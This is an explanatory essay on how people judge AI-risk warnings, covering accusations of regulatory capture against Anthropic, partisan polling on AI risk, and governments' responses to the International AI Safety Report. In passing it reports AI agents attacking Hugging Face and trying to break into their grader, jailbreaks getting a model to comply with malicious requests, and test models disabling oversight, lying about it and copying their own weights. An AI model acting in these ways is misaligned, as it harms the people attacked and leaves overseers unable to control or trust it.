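Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that distrust can grow even without this mistake. The people in their model never find out the truth directly, so they judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning on many issues. They assume that their own reasoning is unbiased, but it may lean slightly toward one side. The correlation between a person's reasoning and a source's reports is:

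aα + bβ

Here a and α are the accuracy of the person and the source, meaning how closely each correlates with the truth. Their biases, b and β, are how closely each correlates with one side's position. In the simplest case, the person knows a and believes b is zero, so they estimate the source's accuracy by dividing the correlation they observe by a.

Suppose a woman can tell very little about AI on her own, so her accuracy is 0.1, and she leans slightly toward alarm, with a bias of 0.05. She follows two sources, each with an accuracy of 0.7. One has a bias of 0.6 toward alarm, and the other has an equal bias toward reassurance. Her reasoning has a correlation of 0.10 with the alarming source and 0.04 with the reassuring one. She divides both correlations by her own accuracy of 0.1 and concludes that the alarming source is perfectly accurate and the reassuring one has an accuracy of only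 0.4. Someone with an equally slight lean toward reassurance would conclude the reverse.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that people who see a wide range of sources can disagree as much as people who see only sources on their own side, or more. But when everyone sees the same unbiased source, they generally disagree little, even if they are biased themselves.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. David Sacks began accusing Anthropic of something like this while he was the White House's AI adviser. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan article that takes his side, quotes him from a May 2025 podcast. He called losing control of AI a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping it far beyond the evidence and suggested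 there was an agenda behind the hype. By October he was accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that the California law his company had supported exempts businesses with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

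The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law would crush startups, but a weaker answer to the general charge, because the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, which adds little work for a company that already does so. The lost revenue is a real sacrifice, but it is better evidence of Anthropic's attitude to China than of whether the company believes its own warnings.

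In August 2026 Sacks called a proposal for federal testing of new models a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He could be right that testing would cause delays even if every warning is sincere. A company can also profit from a true warning. The company's motives affect the strength of the evidence only by changing how likely it would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

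### What an accusation of bias does

An accusation of bias can make an argument less persuasive even if no one refutes it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version also described Sam Altman's political donations or statements and showed a photo of him with a politician from that party.

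| What participants saw first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Milder warning of partisan bias | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strongest warning of partisan bias | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure runs from 16% to 40%. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. A general notice that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the claim that ChatGPT was biased against their side. People who received the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

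Most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect survived, which suggests that attacks like Sacks's would weaken a company's evidence without making it useless. But the study tested only a single short conversation about economics, and the effect on warnings about AI risk could be larger or smaller. Some discounting was also reasonable, because DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as it could while staying truthful.

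### The reception of Amodei's essay

In September 2026 Amodei argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was improving faster than companies could make it safe. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged less serious incidents at Anthropic. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and governments eventually to seek agreements with China.

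The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

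Trump's question is fair, but rules can be costly without bankrupting anyone. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might be willing to slow down only if its competitors did too, so it would ask for binding limits on everyone. A company that wanted to protect its lead would ask for much the same thing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would benefit Anthropic and burden newer companies. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is. The rivals' endorsements don't help much either, since an industry's leaders might welcome such limits out of fear or self-interest.

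Others noticed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes this as an unresolved commercial tension. Telling investors that the industry should slow down is an unusual way to sell shares, although it does imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Amodei also continued his warnings after the shares went on sale. In a second essay at the end of November, he proposed five principles for legislation and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which values the company at about $1.5 trillion, presents the new essay as more of the same self-interest. The timing is some evidence that he wasn't warning people only to sell shares, but it doesn't rule out that he wanted to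 shape the rules.

In 2019, when Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of fears about fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt later warnings.

It is reasonable to judge a source by its false alarms, but the record has to include the times it gave no warning. In the earlier example, a single false alarm is eight times as likely to come from the alarmist developer as from the careful one. If the same developer also released three harmless models without a warning, the full record is about 11 times as likely to come from the careful one. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were also about misuse such as spam, so they weren't necessarily mistaken just because it "didn't destroy civilization".

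Critics dismissed other warnings that month by questioning where they came from. In Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sacks describes Jacob Coxon's public resignation as part of a coordinated media operation to frighten people into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so people have a similar reason to discount his reassurance.

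### Do companies understate the danger?

Some critics suspect AI companies of being too easy on themselves. Coxon complained that OpenAI and Anthropic professed deep concern but didn't slow down. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, feared that Amodei's support for national regulation would lead to a weak federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones. They compared it to what happened during the campaign against facial recognition, when several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

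Sacks suspects Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it, and expects those rules to be too strict. Brennan and colleagues share the suspicion but expect the rules to be too weak. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, takes a position between them. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, she welcomes Amodei's warning but thinks his proposals could be an attempt to head off government regulation. She argues that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones to assess its risks.

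A company could exaggerate some dangers and understate others. Warning that its next model might threaten humanity also advertises how powerful that model will be. Admitting that its current model broke into another company's computers is embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits. A reader who suspects a company of both exaggerating and understating should give more weight to its accident reports than to its forecasts.

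### Warnings against one's own interest

The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that some people lose money or a career by giving a warning, so they have less reason to raise a false alarm. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and a 95% chance that a real danger would prompt a warning. If the chance of a warning without any danger is 80%, hearing one raises the listener's estimate to 5.9%. If the prospect of personal loss reduces that 80% to 10%, the same warning raises the estimate to 33%.

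People often disagree about where someone's interest lies, though. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies, but The Blaze replies that warning about AI has become a way to gain celebrity and political influence. Anthropic's six-week delay looks like it went against the company's interest in a race, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time the company would have needed anyway.

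Resigning in protest is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Employees who do so are usually the most worried, so a large company could lose a few even if most of their colleagues thought the danger was small. A resignation is more informative if the person describes something others can check, such as a test the company ignored. The Blaze makes the same point by asking which company decisions endangered people.

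### Warnings from a rival state

A government may suspect its rival of using warnings about AI to slow it down. After Amodei's essay appeared, Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under China's Communist Party, accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and of wanting to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Alberto quotes the article in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Newspaper commentary isn't a formal statement of Chinese policy, but the suspicion is easy to understand.

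Amodei wants American companies to develop AI more slowly, but he also wants the US to extend its lead over China. He favors limits on chip exports, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in his essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. In his 2025 statement, he had already called the supply of American chips to Chinese data centers the real risk to American leadership in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei would want to restrict China's access to chips even if advanced AI posed no danger to humanity.

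That is a good reason to discount his views on export controls, but a much weaker reason to discount the incidents he cites. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese engineers can test whether their own agents would do something similar.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was far ahead and warned against relying on foreign AI.

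Readers in China had an obvious reason to distrust the tests, since the department that ran them also promotes American business. When other governments restricted DeepSeek earlier that year, China's foreign ministry had objected to the politicization of trade and technology, and the same objection could apply to the evaluation. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a Chinese laboratory could check the 94% figure by running the same jailbreaks itself. The two sides could still disagree about whether the Americans had chosen fair tests.

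Chinese researchers can't easily check claims about American models, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and Anthropic doesn't sell its services to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic's safety warnings are therefore hardest to verify in China, where people have the most reason to doubt them.

### How much can independent evaluators help?

The model by Gentzkow and colleagues suggests that a shared, unbiased source could prevent much of this disagreement, but evaluators need access that only the companies can give them. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI invited them. METR still reported that the agents had tried to break into the program grading them, which is some evidence that METR didn't soften its findings in return for access. But outsiders can't know how many other incidents a company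 didn't let anyone investigate.

Government evaluators can also depend on companies for access. According to Sanger and Volz, the 30-day safety review that Trump created in 2026 is voluntary and doesn't cover open models. Amodei wants evaluators to have permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman has promised to allow this at OpenAI. In his second essay, Amodei goes further and proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, with the government able to block a model's training as well as its release. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on invitations, but they would still need company staff to explain unfamiliar systems and show them where to look.

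Ramos asks who would select the evaluators, and The American Conservative objects to two existing ones, METR and Accenture. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

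An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, which matters most to people who think companies hide danger. Skeptics of catastrophic risk have more reason to distrust an evaluator whose funders are worried about AI, because it may be too quick to see danger. The Chinese government could distrust both evaluators because they are American.

Skeptics and concerned people could get around this by each choosing an evaluator. Both evaluators would have the same access and would agree before the tests on what counts as a failure. Neither side would have to accept the other's evaluator as neutral. Suppose the skeptics' evaluator is reluctant to raise an alarm and would warn about only half of all dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Its warning would raise a skeptic's estimate that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 57%, far more than a warning from the careful developer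 would. For the same reason, a concerned person would learn most from an evaluator that worries easily and finds nothing wrong.

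## Are views on AI risk sorting by party?

Letting each side choose an evaluator would be much less useful if the two sides were political parties, because voters might believe only their own party's evaluator. Partisan sorting happens when positions on an issue come to line up with party membership. In 2026, some American news reports described a growing partisan gap over AI while others described a rare consensus, and there were polls to support both descriptions.

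Views can sort by party without any change in the overall share of people who are worried. Suppose half of 100 Republicans and half of 100 Democrats are worried about AI. If 30 of the worried Republicans stop worrying and 30 more Democrats start, there are still 100 worried people, but they now include 20% of the Republicans and 80% of the Democrats.

### How a belief becomes a badge

Sorting usually begins with party leaders. Few voters have time to study AI, so many rely on politicians they already trust. This doesn't divide voters while leaders of both parties say much the same thing, but once the leaders disagree, their followers tend to disagree too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarized issues, people adopt the position of their own party's politicians and rely less on the arguments.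 Officials who want to win a primary then have a reason to say what their party's voters expect, which makes the party's position clearer to voters.

A factual belief can come to signal which party a person belongs to. If saying that AI might kill everyone marks a person as a Democrat, a Republican who says it risks looking disloyal to friends. Dan Kahan thinks this kind of pressure drives much motivated reasoning. Views can also sort by party without anyone changing their mind about AI, if voters switch parties or elect new officials.

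Views on climate change sorted by party in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, still wanted to cap emissions. But by then many other Republican leaders had turned against such limits, and Republican voters had become more doubtful about the science. By the 2010s, a person's party predicted their view of global warming better than their education did.

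Belief in catastrophic AI risk, trust in AI companies and regulators, and support for particular policies can sort by party at different speeds, but reports about AI often mix them up.

### Belief in the risk

Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 said AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*.

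There is a longer record of answers to a broader question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that between 2023 and June 2025, the share who felt this way fell from about 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. These opposite shifts are not visible in the national figure, which only went from 52% to 50% over the same period (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

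The equal figures of 2025 could therefore have reflected lasting agreement or the point where the parties' trend lines crossed. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, seems to support lasting agreement. In it, 47.0% of Republicans and 48.7% of Democrats considered AI very or extremely risky for society. But respondents answered in October 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings of September 2026.

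Public First, a London research firm, ran Politico's poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, right after those warnings. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by how people voted in 2024.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
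| Any of these three | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

Blaze Media emphasizes the agreement between the two sides, which is close on the most extreme answer. When the three answers are added together, though, Harris voters are 11 percentage points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of this size. In 2023, Trump voters were ahead by 10 points. The two polls used different questions and grouped people by different elections, so the size of the swing is very uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the one Pew found.

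These answers are also weak evidence of how strongly people hold their beliefs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but ranks other issues higher probably hasn't thought much about the question, so party leaders could have a lot of influence on their answer.

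### Trust in companies and regulators

Trust in the government and in companies has changed much more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of people with little or no confidence in each.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
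| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, so the first row probably reflects who was in charge more than anything people had learned about AI. Many Democrats still trusted regulation elsewhere. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

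The change of president doesn't explain the second row as easily, because the leading AI companies were much the same in both years. The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known brands, shows a similar shift. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic, new to the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute may have kept Anthropic from becoming associated with the president's party as other AI companies did.

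The evidence falls well short of supporting the Washington Times's conclusion that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. A 12-point gap between the parties doesn't mean that favorability among Democrats is close to zero, and in the same poll 35% of Democrats said their view of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

It isn't obvious how this difference in trust will affect beliefs about catastrophe, because people who distrust AI companies can discount their warnings as well as their reassurances.

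### Support for rules

Many people in both parties want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties differed much less on how AI would affect the country. In the same survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative effect over the next ten years, according to the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

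The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because people who answer "too little" are also judging the current government. A Democrat and a Republican who want exactly the same rules might answer differently when a Republican is president. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. Annenberg presents this 65-point gap as a sign of low polarization because it was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. The gap is still very large, but it mainly reflects what people think of Trump and Harris.

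Republicans and Democrats agree more when poll questions don't mention the government's performance. In May 2026 another Politico poll found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted strict rules or at least broad principles, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. The parties differed more about speed, with about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

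Part of the difference over speed comes from concern about China. According to Politico's summary of its September poll, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Trump's voters are especially keen to keep America's lead. This matches the president's argument against slowing down. Even so, slightly more of his voters favored a pause than opposed one (44% to 40%).

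### How officials think and vote

Officials' views matter more than voters' for whether safety rules become law. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but differed more over policies such as safety requirements for AI systems and help for workers who lose their jobs.

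These were county, city and township officials, and they answered before the parties' national leaders had said much about AI. Hatz and colleagues found that 52% of the officials didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about it. Officials who feel this way may be especially likely to follow their party once it takes a side, so the narrowing gap of 2023 isn't a good guide to what happened later.

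The best-known sign of agreement in Washington is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* treats the vote as part of a wider bipartisan unease about AI. But a senator could oppose the ban to protect children online or to defend states' rights, without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The vote also hid some disagreement, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear that the ban would fail.

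The parties can still divide on an issue after a near-unanimous vote. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required cuts from rich countries but set no limits for developing ones. Democrats and Republicans could agree on that for different reasons, and over the next decade they moved far apart on climate.

So far, AI divides people within each party as well as between parties. Tech Brew describes a growing split between Republican populists and the party's allies in Silicon Valley. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were the main speakers at a Washington forum called "The Pro-Human Assembly", where Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A Republican voter can hear the president dismiss fears of AI and Bannon, one of his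 best-known former advisers, spread them. These mixed signals probably slow sorting by party.

### Where the campaign money went

Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei help fund, wants stricter oversight. It is unrelated to the London pollster of the same name. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million.

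Both networks back candidates from both parties. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First's candidates included Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah who has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. The networks' most famous fight was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Backing both parties makes sense for groups that want laws passed or blocked whichever party is in power, and it works against sorting.

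Counting winners is a poor way to judge which side persuaded voters. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the twelve that had a result by the morning after the election. Cryptocurrency companies provided much of that money, so these results don't purely reflect voters' views on AI. Candidates can also go against their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

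The industry's richest donors did take sides. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. Many Democrats campaigned against these donors and against data centers, and the party won control of Congress. Some of them now talk about extinction too. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers and warn that their own technology could end humanity. If more Democrats follow his example, voters may start to hear warnings about extinction as a Democratic message.

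The election may also have sorted Congress by party on AI without changing anyone's mind. The new members who want strict rules include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both Democrats who led work on their states' AI laws. Public First had less success with Republicans, several of whom lost despite its support, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A national swing against Republicans probably explains much of this, and it would have removed both supporters and opponents of regulation.

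A movement for AI safety backed by only one party would have trouble passing laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so Democrats can't regulate AI without some Republican support.

### Party loyalty or something else?

Trust has sorted by party, views on policy have partly sorted, and belief in the risk has sorted least. Most Trump voters see AI as at least a moderate danger to humanity, and the 11-point gap between Trump and Harris voters is small for American politics. Voters also don't yet associate the issue strongly with either party. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

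Party leaders may not be the main cause of the reversal since 2023. Age could explain part of it. McClain and Park found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger Americans are more likely to be Democrats, so this change would have made Democrats look more worried even if party loyalty had played no part. Someone could also reasonably think AI is more dangerous when a government they distrust is in charge of it.

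Experiments give little reason to think that political arguments alone will drive people apart over AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They gave some respondents a fictional political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People with hopeful views reacted more to the pessimistic statement and those with gloomy views to the optimistic one, so opinions moved closer together. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their very different political systems.

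But the statements were about jobs and the economy, and Battiston and colleagues didn't attribute them to any party. Sorting theory predicts that most of the polarization comes from the party label. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, a claimed party label didn't harden people's positions, though a chatbot posing as a Democrat is a weak substitute for party leaders repeating the same message for years.

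The next change of president could help separate these explanations. If a Democrat takes office in 2029, Democrats' confidence in federal regulation will probably recover, as Republicans' did under Trump. If Democrats also become less afraid of AI and Republicans more afraid, the 2026 gap mostly reflected which party held the presidency. If Democrats stay more worried under their own president, AI risk will look more like climate change, which worries Democrats more than Republicans whichever party is in office.

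## Why do governments read the same evidence differently?

A new president can change a country's official view of AI risk much faster than voters change their minds. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. His order's list of dangers included "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025, in an order that cited no new evidence about AI.

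One simple explanation for governments' positions is lasting national character, with Americans determined to win, the Chinese leadership determined to stay in control, and Europeans fond of rules. Scholars have more careful versions of this idea.

### Strategic culture and public proof

In 1977 the political scientist Jack Snyder wrote a report on Soviet nuclear thinking for RAND, a research institute that advises the US military. American planners hoped that a nuclear war could stay small if each side fired a few weapons and then paused to bargain. In their models, they assumed that Soviet leaders would reason as they did. Snyder argued that the Soviet military might not pause at all, because its different institutions and history had led it to try to limit damage by destroying the enemy's forces. He called this a strategic culture, meaning a state's inherited assumptions about threats,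 rivals and the use of power.

Alastair Iain Johnston, who studies Chinese foreign policy, pointed out in 1995 that many writers counted a state's behavior as part of its culture, so culture could never fail to explain that behavior. He proposed a stricter test. A researcher should first read a country's strategic texts for their views on how common conflict is, whether rivals can be bargained with, and whether force works. The researcher should then check whether the texts rank the options consistently over long periods, and only then whether leaders act on that ranking. Johnston applied this test to the Ming dynasty's dealings with the Mongols and found that officials often used Confucian language about virtue and restraint but preferred to attack when they were strong enough.

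Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, focuses on what each country accepts as proof. In *Designs on Nature* (2005) she compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. Americans tended to let rival experts attack each other's claims in public, and they trusted numbers. The British put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service, while Germans put more trust in committees where the main interest groups had reached agreement.

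Suppose governments that differ in these ways all receive the same scientific report on AI. If strategic culture matters most, each government would likely focus on the dangers that resemble the threats it already expects, even after a change of leadership. If Jasanoff is right, governments would likely also disagree about whether the report proves anything, depending on who wrote it and how.

### What the shared report concludes

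Governments have a shared account of the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, agreed at the summit that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The report's first edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second, with guidance from more than 100 experts and a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The contributors include people from both sides of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

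Both editions describe experts as deeply divided about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Experts disagree because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. Loss of control would occur only if a system had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important, such as a power grid or cloud computing.

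The evidence in the second edition can support more than one reading. In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. At least one copied what it had been told was its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control, and that nobody can yet tell whether the early signs will grow into a real danger. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes the attack on Hugging Face.

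The International AI Safety Report does not recommend any policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may impose useless or harmful rules, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A minister can therefore argue for either waiting or acting by quoting one half of the dilemma, without misreading the report.

Even the forewords to the 2026 edition emphasize different things. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, writes of the "daunting challenges" that come with the pace of progress. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, hopes that shared understanding will build trust and speed up adoption, so that AI brings "security, opportunity and growth". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose country hosted the next summit, connects safety with inclusion and wants fair access to computing power and data.

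### How four governments responded

The first edition came out less than two weeks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, where about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason, that the declaration didn't deal seriously enough with national security. The declaration hardly covered loss of control, so the refusals don't show what either government thought of that risk.

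Since then, the American government has focused mostly on winning the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", though it also calls for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. When the second edition of the safety report came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, although it had backed the first. American researchers still helped write it, and several American AI companies reviewed it. Seven months later, Sanger and Volz report, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered. He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it lost the race.

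China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". A second version a year later added a principle of preventing loss of control. But the framework also covers many other risks, including threats to social order and to China's political system, and the government says it aims to give development and security equal weight. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values". So when Chinese leaders call for AI to stay under human control, they also mean that the state should control it.

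Johnston advises comparing words with actions. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and the government lets them. Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can recall an open model once it is out, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A government that put a high probability on losing control of AI soon would probably have stopped these releases. Officials may think that the danger is real but far away, or that the commercial benefit is worth the risk.

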